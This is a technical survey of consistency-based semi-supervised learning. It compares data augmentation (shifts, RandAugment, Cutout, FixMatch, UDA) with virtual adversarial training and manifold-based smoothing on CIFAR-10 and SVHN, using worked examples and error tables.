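| Intended shift (pixels) | Movement of the stripes (pixels) | Contrast, relative to the original | Error, as a share of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.86 | 81% |
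| 4 | 1.61 | 3.30 | 186% |

The stripes never move more than two pixels, a quarter of their spacing, however long the step. Finer detail makes the problem worse. With stripes that repeat every four pixels, a one-pixel shift already has an error of 81 percent. Blurring extends the range by removing fine detail, but the classifier may need that detail.

A mirror flip has no tangent vector, because an image can't be flipped slightly. For flips and shifts of several pixels, the practical solution is to transform the image and compute the classifier's prediction on the result. This gives up the efficiency that Simard and colleagues wanted. But their objection was to copies that barely differ from the original, so it is much weaker for copies that differ a lot.

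### A controlled test of augmentation quality

Nobody knows the exact data manifold of natural photographs, so experiments on them can't measure how much of it an augmentation covers. Ghosh and Thiery therefore built artificial data with a known manifold. Each example starts as a list $z$ of ten numbers, drawn from one of two bell-shaped distributions, one per class. A fixed random network $\Phi$ with 30 hidden neurons turns $z$ into 100 numbers, and the classifier receives only these 100 numbers. The data thus lie on a ten-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space. They used ten labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

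The augmentation perturbs the hidden coordinates and maps the result back to the surface:

$$\tilde{x} = \Phi(z + \varepsilon\omega),$$

where $\omega$ is random noise with variance one in each coordinate. Every perturbed example therefore lies exactly on the manifold. Noise added directly to the 100 visible numbers would on average have only a tenth of its squared length along the surface.

The strength $\varepsilon$ mattered a great deal. At 0.03, the classifier did no better than one trained without a consistency loss, and at 1.0 it also generalised poorly. Ghosh and Thiery explain that points perturbed this strongly are unlike the training data, even though they are still on the surface. Some perturbed points may also no longer match their labels, because noise in all ten coordinates moves points along the line between the two classes. If the centres of the clouds were 4 apart, 2.3 percent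 of each class would lie past the midpoint. Noise with $\varepsilon = 1$ would raise this share to 7.9 percent, but noise with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ only to 2.8 percent.

A second test kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 but perturbed only the first $k$ of the ten coordinates, with $k$ between 5 and 10. The test loss was worse for smaller $k$. This fits the view that a consistency loss carries label information only in the directions that the augmentation covers. But perturbing fewer coordinates also makes the perturbation shorter, with a typical length of about 0.67 at $k = 5$ and 0.95 at $k = 10$. Weaker perturbations may therefore explain part of the worse test loss.

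Varying the weight of the consistency loss over two orders of magnitude made little difference, and Mean Teacher gave results similar to those of the plain Π-model. Ghosh and Thiery conclude that augmentation is the main reason consistency methods succeed. Their experiment supports this only for a small network on one small artificial problem.

They argue that shifts, rotations and changes of scale cover too little of the variation in photographs. These transformations have only four adjustable numbers in total (two for the shift and one each for rotation and scale), while photographs vary in many more ways. Elastic distortions and changes of brightness or colour cover some of these.

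### From small shifts to RandAugment

The Π-model used only the simplest transformations. On CIFAR-10, Laine and Aila randomly shifted each of an image's two copies by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, choosing the shifts separately. They also flipped images at random, but gave both copies the same orientation, so the consistency loss never compared an image directly with its mirror image. This lowered the error by about half a percentage point compared with flipping each copy independently.

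With 4,000 labels, adding shifts and flips lowered the error of purely supervised training by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the Π-model. The Π-model may have gained more because it applied them to 50,000 images instead of 4,000. But on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, supervised training gained more. With 10,000 labels there, the same transformations lowered the supervised error by 6.7 points and the Π-model's by 4.2.

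Sajjadi and colleagues used a wider range of transformations. For SVHN, they cropped images at random positions and rotated them by up to 20 degrees. For CIFAR-10, they combined shifts, rotations, flips, stretching and shearing, and turned all of these off for the last ten passes through the data. Their loss compares every pair among $n$ copies, which is the same as penalising how widely the predictions $f_j$ scatter around their average $\bar{f}$:

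$$\sum_{j<k}\|f_j - f_k\|^2 = n\sum_j \|f_j - \bar{f}\|^2.$$

If four copies of the horse photograph get horse probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, both sides of the equation equal 0.2 for that class. No copy serves as the clean reference, so a badly distorted copy pulls the other predictions towards its own prediction.

One set of their SVHN experiments used neither dropout nor random pooling, so the transformations were the only source of variation. With labels for 1 percent of the training images, the consistency loss and the penalty favouring a single class together cut the error by a factor of about 2.5. On CIFAR-10, the same two terms lowered the error only from 13.60 to 11.29 percent. The baseline there was already strong because the labelled images had undergone the same heavy transformations, which left less room for improvement.

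UDA, the method of Xie and colleagues, takes its transformations from RandAugment. RandAugment grew out of AutoAugment, which searches for the combination of image operations that gives the best results on labelled data, but RandAugment picks operations at random instead. UDA augments each image in two steps. Each step picks one of 15 operations, gives it a random strength and applies it with probability one half. The operations include rotating, shearing, inverting the colours, changing the contrast and covering part of the image. There are 225 ordered pairs of operations, before counting their strengths.

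UDA computes its target from a copy of the image that it has only cropped and flipped, and holds that target fixed, as VAT does. It also skips images on which the model is unsure and sharpens the remaining targets by raising each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to one. For the horse photograph, this changes the target from (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.996, 0.004).

### One image in FixMatch

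FixMatch simplifies this further by turning the target into a single class. At each step, training uses $B$ labelled images $x_b$ with classes $y_b$ and $M$ unlabelled images $u_m$. Let $a$ be a random weak augmentation and $A$ a random strong one. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p_\theta\big(y_b \mid a(x_b)\big)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\max_k q_{m,k} \ge \tau\big]\,\log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}_m \mid A(u_m)\big),$$

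where $q_m = p_\theta(\cdot \mid a(u_m))$ is the prediction on the weakly augmented copy and $\hat{y}_m$ is its most probable class. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues set $B = 64$, $M = 448$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.95$.

Suppose the horse photograph is one of the 448 unlabelled images. A training step treats it as follows:

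1. The weak augmentation flips the photograph and shifts it three pixels to the left. (The limit is 12.5 percent of the width, or four pixels.)
2. The network gives this copy a horse probability of 0.97. Since 0.97 exceeds 0.95, "horse" becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The strong augmentation starts again from the original, rotates it by 25 degrees, removes most of its colour and covers a square patch with grey.
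4. The network gives this copy 0.40 for horse, 0.35 for deer and 0.25 for dog. Its loss is −log 0.40, or 0.916.
5. The gradient with respect to the raw score for horse is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, and for deer it is 0.35. Training therefore raises the first score and lowers the second.

If the model had given the weak copy a probability of only 0.90 for horse, the photograph would have contributed nothing at this step. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training and more do later, so the unlabelled loss grows without any schedule for $\lambda$. Over about a million training steps, each CIFAR-10 image comes up roughly 9,400 times, usually with a different distortion.

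The pseudo-label is useful because the two copies differ in difficulty. The network can recognise the horse in the weakly augmented copy and has to learn to recognise it in the strongly augmented one. Sohn and colleagues tested this by changing the augmentations, using one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. When they computed the pseudo-label from a strongly augmented copy, training diverged early on. When they used weak augmentation for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45 percent and then fell to 12 percent, barely better than guessing. With two weak copies, the pseudo-label mostly matches what the network already predicts, so the network learns little from it and nothing stops errors from reinforcing themselves. When they computed the pseudo-label from an unaugmented image, the network overfitted its own pseudo-labels.

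FixMatch also worked better when its strong augmentation combined Cutout, which covers a square patch of the image, with other transformations. FixMatch applies Cutout to every strongly augmented image. The error was 4.84 percent with the full combination, and rose to 6.15 percent both without Cutout and with Cutout alone.

FixMatch can also use CTAugment to learn how strong its distortions should be. CTAugment divides the strength of each operation into ranges and gives each range a weight. During training, it distorts labelled images at random strengths and measures how close the network's predictions come to the true labels. Ranges at which the network still predicts the label well get more weight and are used more often on unlabelled images. CTAugment and RandAugment usually gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On STL-10, which has larger photographs and some unlabelled images from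 other classes, the error was 5.17 percent with CTAugment and 7.98 percent with RandAugment.

### Why might strong augmentation help?

Xie and colleagues describe three advantages of good image augmentations over small pixel changes. First, the augmentations are valid, meaning that they produce realistic examples with the same label as the original. Second, they are diverse, because they can change an image a great deal, whereas Gaussian noise makes only local changes. Third, they supply assumptions suited to the task, which the paper calls targeted inductive biases.

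The first two reasons conflict, since a larger change is more likely to alter the label. UDA's experiments on text show this trade-off. UDA augments a review by translating it from English into French and back, with a temperature setting that controls how much the wording varies. At a temperature of 0, every paraphrase of a sentence is the same, while at 1 the paraphrases are varied but barely readable. Temperatures between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best.

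UDA's error on CIFAR-10 fell gradually as Xie and colleagues allowed RandAugment more kinds of operation, which directly supports the claim that diverse augmentations help. The claim that augmented images must be realistic has weaker support. FixMatch's version of RandAugment can reduce an image to 5 percent of its original brightness, and Sohn and colleagues write that strongly augmented images almost certainly lie outside the data distribution. Preserving an image's label seems to matter more than keeping the image realistic. The failure at $\varepsilon = 1.0$ in the artificial experiment is consistent with this if changed labels partly caused it.

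The third reason explains why the best augmentation varies between tasks. Laine and Aila flipped the CIFAR-10 images but not the SVHN ones, because a mirrored digit may no longer be a valid digit. To classify encyclopaedia entries by topic, UDA replaces uninformative words and keeps rare, characteristic ones, because translation might lose the keywords that identify the topic. Xie and colleagues also found that augmentations which help supervised training help consistency training too. On CIFAR-10, switching from crops and flips to RandAugment lowered the error by 1.1 percentage points in supervised training with all the labels and by 6.6 points in consistency training with 4,000 labels. They compared only three augmentations per dataset, which is little evidence for a general rule.

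### Is augmentation a hidden form of supervision?

Because a person chooses the transformations, one objection is that calling the images unlabelled is misleading, since human supervision has entered by another route.

AutoAugment is the clearest case, since it needs labelled images to choose its operations. Sohn and colleagues consider this a problem when labels are scarce, so they prefer RandAugment and CTAugment. RandAugment avoids the search but still depends indirectly on labels. Its operations come from AutoAugment, and Xie and colleagues chose it because it had worked well in supervised learning on fully labelled datasets.

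The translation models in UDA raise a similar question, because they learned from human translations. Xie and colleagues reply that translation is quite different from text classification, that the models use no classification labels, and that one pair of models serves many tasks. The same reply works fairly well for images. A person has to label each photograph separately but can write one list of transformations for all of them. UDA, for example, applied RandAugment to CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet.

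Ghosh and Thiery accept the premise of the objection. They describe augmentation as an efficient way to put expert knowledge into training, and think any such knowledge is worth using when data are scarce. That seems right as practical advice, but the objection still matters for explaining the results, because a method with RandAugment may beat a baseline without it even if the unlabelled images contribute nothing.

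As a check, Sohn and colleagues trained the same network with RandAugment on only the labelled CIFAR-10 images. The table gives test errors in percent.

| Labels | Labelled images only, with RandAugment | FixMatch with RandAugment |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.01 | 13.81 |
| 250 | 39.12 | 5.07 |
| 4,000 | 12.74 | 4.26 |

The transformations alone do not explain these differences, because training used them in both columns. UDA's results also suggest this. With 250 labels and the same augmentations, its error rose from 5.43 to 35.41 percent when Xie and colleagues cut the number of unlabelled images from 50,000 to 5,000.

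## Do augmentations beat adversarial perturbations in direct comparisons?

On CIFAR-10, weak augmentation does somewhat worse than VAT, while strong augmentation does much better. Few experiments isolate the effect of the perturbation, because most also change the network, the tuning or the training targets.

### One network and equal tuning

Oliver and colleagues trained the same network, a Wide ResNet with about 1.5 million weights, for 500,000 steps with every method. They ran 1,000 tuning trials each for every method and for a baseline trained only on the labeled images. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 20.26 percent for the baseline, 16.37 percent for the Π-model, 15.87 percent for Mean Teacher and 13.86 percent for VAT. Adding an entropy penalty, which discourages uncertain predictions, lowered VAT's error to 13.13 percent.

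Every method, including VAT and the baseline, trained on CIFAR-10 images with weak augmentation (random mirror flips and shifts of up to two pixels) and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. The Π-model's consistency loss compares two randomly altered copies of an image, while VAT's compares one copy with an adversarially perturbed version of it. The gap of 2.5 percentage points therefore measures the effect of replacing weak augmentation and random noise with an adversarial perturbation in the consistency loss. The gap is about four times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

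On SVHN with 1,000 labels, VAT and Mean Teacher had nearly the same error, 5.63 and 5.65 percent, while the Π-model had 7.19 percent. Mean Teacher uses the same kind of random perturbation as the Π-model but has steadier targets. On this dataset, those targets reduced error about as much as VAT's adversarial perturbations did.

Someone working on a new problem might not be able to reproduce this ranking with a small validation set. With 400 validation images, a tenth of the labelled CIFAR-10 set, an error rate near 14 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the two-point gap between VAT and Mean Teacher could easily vanish or reverse. Oliver and colleagues found that on SVHN, validation sets a tenth the size of the labelled training set were too small to tell the methods apart.

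Singh, Boubekki and colleagues (2025) repeated much of the comparison in *SuperCM* while testing a clustering loss that can be added to existing methods. They used the same network design and similar weak augmentation. Without the clustering loss, the error rates on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels were 15.92 percent for the Π-model, 15.47 percent for Mean Teacher and 13.18 percent for VAT, close to the 2018 results. With 600 labels, VAT's lead over the Π-model grew to almost ten percentage points.

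On SVHN with 1,000 labels, however, their VAT had an error of 16.77 percent, worse than the 12.57 percent from training on the labels alone and the 8.12 percent from the Π-model. Poorly chosen settings are the most likely cause, since Oliver and colleagues had reached 5.63 percent using VAT with the same number of labels. Singh and colleagues list a single weight for VAT's loss across datasets, and the best perturbation length is also known to differ between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

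### Adding shifts and flips to VAT

Miyato and colleagues ran VAT on a larger network with and without weak augmentation (shifts and flips). Augmentation cut the CIFAR-10 error from 14.18 to 11.36 percent for VAT alone, and from 13.15 to 10.55 percent for VAT with the entropy penalty. They concluded that the effects of VAT and augmentation do not overlap much, so the two can be combined.

The Π-model's results on the same type of network allow a rough estimate of the overlap. Augmentation lowered the Π-model's error by 4.2 points and VAT's by 2.8 points, about two thirds as much. If the effects had been fully additive, VAT with augmentation would have reached an error of about 10 percent. The estimate is loose because different groups trained the two models (Laine and Aila trained the Π-model, and Miyato and colleagues trained VAT).

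The size of VAT's gain is a little surprising, because its consistency loss never compared an image with a shifted or flipped copy, so nothing directly required their predictions to agree. Shifts and flips had also lowered the error of Laine and Aila's purely supervised network by only 0.7 points. One possible explanation is that VAT smooths the classifier around every shifted copy and the neighbourhoods of some copies meet, which would link their predictions indirectly.

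On SVHN, however, the Π-model with weak augmentation had a lower error than VAT with the same augmentation but no entropy penalty (4.82 against 5.42 percent). The Π-model also had the lower error when neither method used augmentation (5.43 against 5.77 percent). On CIFAR-10, the wider range of transformations used by Sajjadi and colleagues had already matched VAT, with an error of 11.29 percent, although on a different network.

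### Cutout and RandAugment

Xie and colleagues varied the augmentation within UDA. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 10.94 percent with crops and flips, 5.43 percent with Cutout and 4.32 percent with RandAugment.

Cutout alone thus produced 83 percent of the improvement, although it only hides a square patch of the image. If the patch covers a horse's head, the network has to recognise the animal from its legs and body. Shifts of a few pixels and small amounts of noise never remove a whole part of an object. RandAugment's varied operations added a further 1.1 points, a useful but much smaller gain.

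Xie and colleagues also compared UDA with RandAugment against VAT at different numbers of labels. They took the VAT and Π-model results from the paper that introduced MixMatch, another semi-supervised method. The table gives test errors in percent.

| Labels | Π-model, CIFAR-10 | VAT, CIFAR-10 | UDA, CIFAR-10 | VAT, SVHN | UDA, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.02 | 36.03 | 5.43 | 8.41 | 2.72 |
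| 500 | 41.82 | 26.11 | 4.80 | 7.44 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 31.53 | 18.68 | 4.75 | 5.98 | 2.23 |
| 2,000 | 23.07 | 14.40 | 4.73 | 4.85 | 2.20 |
| 4,000 | 17.41 | 11.05 | 4.32 | 4.20 | 2.28 |

When the number of CIFAR-10 labels falls from 4,000 to 250, VAT's error more than triples, while UDA's rises by only a quarter. This may be because strong augmentation spreads labels to images further from the labelled ones. With 25 labels per class, most images have no labelled image nearby in pixel distance, so VAT makes the network's predictions for them stable whether or not they are correct.

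### Could something else explain the gap?

UDA and VAT differ in more than the noise, although Xie and colleagues write that the difference is essentially the noise. UDA also ignores images on which the model is unsure and sharpens its targets. Only the augmentation changed between the three UDA runs, and the run with crops and flips had an error of 10.94 percent, almost the same as VAT's 11.05 percent. UDA's other techniques were therefore not enough to put it clearly ahead of VAT, though they may help more when the augmentation is strong.

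In FixMatch, Sohn and colleagues tested the treatment of targets separately, using 250 CIFAR-10 labels. Lowering the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels raised the error by more than 1.5 points. Replacing the single-class target with a sharpened distribution made no significant difference as long as the threshold was kept. Both effects are much smaller than the gap of about 31 points between VAT and UDA at 250 labels.

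How a method turns predictions into targets matters more when labels are very scarce. This is the main difference between UDA and FixMatch, which can both use RandAugment. Sohn and colleagues ran both in the same code. With 4,000 labels, the error was 4.88 percent for UDA and 4.26 percent for FixMatch. With 40 labels, it was 29.05 percent for UDA and 13.81 percent for FixMatch. Some of the larger gap may be luck, since results with four labels per class depend heavily on which images are labeled.

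Differences between implementations are a more serious problem. For Mean Teacher on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Oliver and colleagues measured an error of 15.87 percent, Xie and colleagues quote 10.36 percent, and Sohn and colleagues report 9.19 percent. All three used the same Wide ResNet design. The optimiser may be partly responsible, because Oliver and colleagues used Adam, which Sohn and colleagues found worse than ordinary gradient descent with momentum. The 6.7-point spread is as large as the gap between VAT and UDA with the same number of labels.

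Xie and colleagues partly addressed this by running MixMatch in their own code, where its error was 7.00 percent, compared with 6.24 percent in the original paper. Their code gave MixMatch no advantage, so the code is less likely to explain UDA's success.

The network can affect the error as much as the code does. Oliver and colleagues trained a large network called Shake-Shake on only the 4,000 labelled images, with Cutout and other heavy regularisation, and reached 13.4 percent error. This was slightly better than VAT on their small network, even though VAT also used 41,000 unlabelled images. Mean Teacher's published error fell from 12.31 percent on a network with 3.1 million weights to 6.28 percent on one with 26 million. UDA's network had only 1.5 million weights, so network size can't explain its lead over these results.

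Comparing each method with weak augmentation avoids some of these problems. VAT's error was 15 to 17 percent lower than the Π-model's on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels when both ran in the same code. Within UDA, replacing crops and flips with RandAugment lowered the error by 61 percent. The two baselines differ, but strong augmentation still seems to reduce error far more than adversarial perturbations do on this dataset.

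MixMatch also beat VAT, with an error rate of 6.24 percent, using only weak augmentation of each image. It averages predictions over several augmented copies of an image, sharpens the average and then trains on blends of two images. A blend might contain 70 percent of a horse photograph and 30 percent of a ship photograph, with a target mixed in the same proportions. Blending is also a large perturbation, but it requires no list of image operations.

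### Direction and type of perturbation

In the experiments above, VAT differs from augmentation in both the type of perturbation and how its direction is chosen. Suzuki and Sato came closer to separating these two factors by training the same network with adversarial noise alone as well as with random and adversarial transformations.

On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial transformations to adversarial noise lowered the error by 2.0 points, from 13.68 to 11.70 percent, while choosing the transformation and noise adversarially instead of randomly lowered it by 1.0 point. On SVHN, the adversarial choice helped more, lowering the error by 3.0 points compared with 2.2 for adding transformations. Random transformations had a higher error there than VAT, which uses only adversarial noise (6.06 versus 5.32 percent). The type of perturbation and its direction both matter, and which matters more depends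 on the images.

The comparison is probably biased toward the adversarial method. Suzuki and Sato tuned the limits on transformation size for the adversarial method on CIFAR-10, then used the same limits for the random method. Random transformations might have worked better with wider limits, just as random noise often needs to be larger than adversarial noise.

They also varied how much freedom the adversarial search had. All the runs in this table include adversarial noise.

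| Added transformation | What the search can change | CIFAR-10 error (%) | SVHN error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (VAT) | noise only | 13.68 | 5.32 |
| Colour weighting | one factor per colour channel | 14.33 | 5.19 |
| Affine | six numbers for the whole image | 11.70 | 3.10 |
| Thin plate spline | a grid of 16 control points | 13.06 | 4.12 |
| Flow field | the position of every pixel | 14.27 | 4.93 |

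Among the three spatial transformations, those that could move pixels more freely gave worse results. An affine transformation keeps straight lines straight, so a horse still has a horse's shape. A flow field can move every pixel separately and break the object apart, and on CIFAR-10 it made results worse overall.

VAT's adversarial search can't simply reuse RandAugment's list of operations. Random sampling works if most of the transformations it draws preserve the label, but an adversarial search needs even the worst one to do so. For example, RandAugment seldom darkens an image almost to black, but an adversarial search might do so for image after image. The search also needs transformations that vary smoothly from no change, which excludes mirror flips.

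Suzuki and Sato's method helped most when labels were scarce. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, its error was 36.31 percent, compared with 50.20 percent for their best baseline. But UDA's error was 5.43 percent with the same number of labels and the same network architecture. The implementations differ, but such a large gap suggests that using a wide range of transformations matters more than picking the most adversarial one from a narrow range.

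Using Mean Teacher, Do and colleagues compared applying their extra loss at the most uncertain point near each image with applying it at a random point the same distance away. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, the most uncertain point gave clearly lower errors at distances of 7 and 10 but had no advantage at 20 and 40. The point is chosen using a gradient, which describes the classifier only near the image, so at long distances it was probably little better than a random one.

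A chosen direction also depends on the classifier used to compute it. On SVHN, the extra loss raised the Π-model's error from 13.37 to 15.04 percent with 250 labels, but lowered it with 500 or 1,000. Do and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on so few labels has not learned the right features, so its gradients point the wrong way. Random augmentation avoids this problem because it does not use the classifier.

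### When there is no obvious augmentation

For a row of blood test results or a list of numbers representing a word, nobody may know a transformation that keeps the label.

MNIST with the pixels' arrangement ignored is a rough substitute for such data. With 100 labels, several methods that learn a model of the inputs did slightly better there than VAT. The best was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce artificial examples and another to tell them from real ones. Its error was 0.93 percent, against VAT's 1.36 percent. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the same type of GAN had an error of 18.63 percent on practically the same small network, no better than RPT and nearly four points worse than VAT.

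VAT's main success outside images was on text. In 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow reached an error rate of 5.91 percent on IMDb film reviews. A later method that included VAT reached 4.32 percent, which Xie and colleagues list as the best result before large pretrained language models.

Researchers have since developed augmentations for text. Xie and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, with 2,500 labels and six million unlabelled reviews. The error was 50.80 percent with the labels alone and 41.35 percent when UDA used translation into French and back. Replacing words at random requires almost no knowledge of language, yet it reduced the error to 43.38 percent, which is nearly four fifths of the improvement from translation.

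Both results may depend on another technique, in which UDA left out labelled reviews that the network already classified with high confidence and gradually relaxed this rule during training. This kept the network from memorising its few labels while it was still learning from the unlabelled reviews. Without it, UDA with translation had an error of 50.81 percent, no better than using the labels alone. Xie and colleagues did not run VAT on this task, so there is no direct comparison with translation.

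Blending examples is a strong alternative to VAT when no augmentation is available, because it works on any list of numbers. Interpolation Consistency Training (ICT) blends two unlabelled inputs and trains the network to predict the same blend of their two predictions. This is a stronger requirement than local smoothness, because the prediction must change in proportion as the input moves from one example to the other. On CIFAR-100, Singh and colleagues measured errors of 49.74 percent for ICT and 62.43 percent for VAT with 2,500 labels, and 33.94 and 39.88 percent with 10,000 labels. ICT used a different optimiser, and both methods also used weak image augmentation, so the result may not carry over to other data.

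VAT is harder to apply to tables than to images because it limits the total length of a perturbation, and in a table that length depends on the columns' units. If one column gives age in years and another gives weight in grams, a perturbation of length 5 can change the age by five years but the weight by only five grams. Rescaling the columns helps, but it assumes that a typical change in one column is as harmless as a typical change in another. Categorical columns are harder still, because a value such as "smoker" can't change by a small amount. One remedy is to perturb learned embeddings of the categories, as VAT does with words.

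Spectra, which record brightness at many wavelengths, are an intermediate case. Detector noise and small errors in the wavelength scale don't change which substance is present, and random perturbations can imitate both. An adversarial perturbation could instead concentrate on the few wavelengths that identify the substance and erase its signature. The consistency loss would then train the classifier to ignore those wavelengths.

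Sohn and colleagues suggest replacing strong augmentation in FixMatch with adversarial perturbations or blending, since neither depends on the type of data. Results on images are a poor guide to which would work better on tables or spectra. A sensible test would compare random noise, VAT, blending and an equally tuned baseline trained only on labeled data.

### Results on the same network design

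The table gives test errors in percent for the same Wide ResNet design, with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN. Implementations differ, so only results in the same row should be compared. Comparisons within a row are less reliable for Xie and colleagues, whose Π-model and VAT figures come from another paper. Suzuki and Sato add an entropy penalty to both VAT and random transformations. The last column shows results for random affine transformations in their rows and for RandAugment in the others.

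| Experiments | Dataset | Labels only | Π-model | VAT | Larger random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20.26 | 16.37 | 13.86 | – |
| Suzuki and Sato | CIFAR-10 | 20.35 | 16.24 | 13.68 | 12.71 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 21.35 | 15.92 | 13.18 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | 17.41 | 11.05 | 4.32 |
| Sohn and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | 14.01 | – | 4.26 |
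| Oliver and colleagues | SVHN | 12.83 | 7.19 | 5.63 | – |
| Suzuki and Sato | SVHN | 12.33 | 7.81 | 5.32 | 6.06 |
| Singh and colleagues | SVHN | 12.57 | 8.12 | 16.77 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | SVHN | – | 8.60 | 5.98 | 2.23 |
| Sohn and colleagues | SVHN | – | 7.54 | – | 2.28 |

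## Should a classifier be smooth in every direction or only along the data?

Shifting a photograph of a horse gives another picture that a camera could have taken, but adding adversarial noise usually doesn't. If natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, the shift moves the image along the manifold, while most of the noise moves it off. VAT smooths the classifier in whichever direction changes the prediction most, whether or not that direction follows the manifold.

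### Two rings in a plane

Suppose that natural inputs lie on two rings with the same centre. Class 0 is on the inner ring, with radius 0.9, and class 1 on the outer ring, with radius 1.1. At the point (0.9, 0), the tangent direction (0, 1) runs along the inner ring, and the normal direction (1, 0) points straight off it. The perturbation (0.06, 0.08) therefore has a tangent part (0, 0.08) and a normal part (0.06, 0). In higher dimensions, if the columns of a matrix $A$ are independent tangent vectors that span the tangent space, the two parts of a perturbation $r$ are

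$$r_\parallel = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top r, \qquad r_\perp = r - r_\parallel.$$

Suppose two classifiers are both correct everywhere on the rings. One has its boundary halfway between the rings, at radius 1, while the other changes its prediction 0.01 away from each ring. They are equally accurate on natural inputs, but a perturbation of length 0.01 can make the second one misclassify an input. Behaviour off the rings therefore matters mainly for robustness. It affects accuracy only if noise moves natural inputs off the rings.

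Smoothness along the rings (tangent) affects accuracy more directly than smoothness across them (normal). For three evenly spaced labels to cover the whole inner ring, each must spread about 0.9 in either direction. Tangent smoothing can spread a label from one unlabelled point to the next around the ring, but normal smoothing can't.

The safe step length also depends on the direction. From (0.9, 0), a step of 0.2 along the tangent ends at radius 0.92, still close to the inner ring. A step of 0.2 outward along the normal ends on the outer ring, so a consistency loss with that perturbation would train the classifier to give both classes the same prediction.

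### Tangent-normal adversarial regularisation

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, tested VAT on these two rings, with 3,000 unlabelled points and three labelled points per ring. VAT had an error of 23.80 percent, compared with 32.95 percent for training on the labels alone. Their method, which smooths the two directions separately, made no errors when given the true rings and combined with an entropy penalty. When it used rings estimated by an auto-encoder, its error was 12.45 percent.

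For images, the method works as follows:

1. Train a variational auto-encoder (VAE), which encodes an image as a list $z$ and decodes it as $g(z)$. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, $z$ has 512 numbers.
2. Take the decoder's Jacobian $J$. Each column is the direction in which the image changes when one number in $z$ changes, and together the columns span the estimated tangent space.
3. Find the tangent perturbation $J\eta$ that changes the prediction most, by maximising $\tfrac12\eta^\top J^\top H J\eta$ subject to $\|J\eta\| \le \varepsilon_1$. Here $H$ is the same Hessian as in VAT.
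4. Search for a second perturbation, of length $\varepsilon_2$, with a penalty for overlapping with the tangent perturbation.
5. Train the classifier to keep its prediction stable under both perturbations, and add the entropy penalty.

The third step resembles VAT's power iteration but also solves a system of linear equations, because equal-sized steps in $z$ don't produce equal changes in the image. Like VAT, the method never constructs its matrices explicitly.

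The fourth step is an approximation, because making a perturbation perpendicular to all 512 tangent directions would take too much computation. Yu and colleagues made it perpendicular only to the direction found in the third step, so their "normal" perturbations may still move an image along the manifold.

The table gives test errors in percent, without augmentation. FashionMNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing.

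| Dataset and labels | VAT | Tangent part only | Normal part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 100 | 27.69 | 26.45 | 27.83 | 23.35 |
| FashionMNIST, 1,000 | 14.51 | 14.02 | 15.44 | 12.86 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 4.28 | 5.62 | 4.05 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13.15 | 13.87 | 15.91 | 12.06 |

Using both parts gave the lowest error on every dataset. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the tangent part alone did better than the normal part alone, but on SVHN the normal part did better and even beat VAT. The best perturbation lengths followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, they were 5 for the tangent perturbation and 1 for the normal one, while on SVHN they were 0.2 and 2. The best smoothing thus depends on the dataset, which is a reason to tune the two lengths separately.

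The combined method makes about 8 percent fewer errors than VAT on CIFAR-10, a modest gain that may not come entirely from the manifold. It has two adversarial penalties and three tuned settings, while VAT has one penalty and usually one tuned setting. The VAT figures for SVHN and CIFAR-10 also come from Miyato and colleagues, who prepared the CIFAR-10 images differently.

A search restricted to a random 512-dimensional subspace would have been a useful control. By the scaling rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the shortest perturbation in such a subspace that changes the prediction is only about 2.4 times as long as the shortest one overall. A tangent search could therefore find strong adversarial perturbations even if the VAE had learned little about the manifold.

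*Manifold regularization with GANs for semi-supervised learning* (2018) compares the two kinds of smoothing more directly, by adding each to the same generative adversarial network. Smoothing in every direction helped somewhat, and smoothing along the manifold helped more. But the difference seems small. The error on CIFAR-10 was 14.75 percent with smoothing in every direction, and Yu and colleagues list 14.45 percent for a network of this kind with manifold smoothing, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

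### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They made a dataset with a known manifold by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, then looked for the closest point on the manifold to each successful adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold nearly at right angles.

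"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" finds adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the numbers that generate an image instead of its pixels. The method encodes an image as $z$ and searches for a small change $\zeta$ that makes the classifier wrong on the decoded image $g(z + \zeta)$. It uses a separate generative model for each class to keep the true label the same. The resulting changes are recognisable, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

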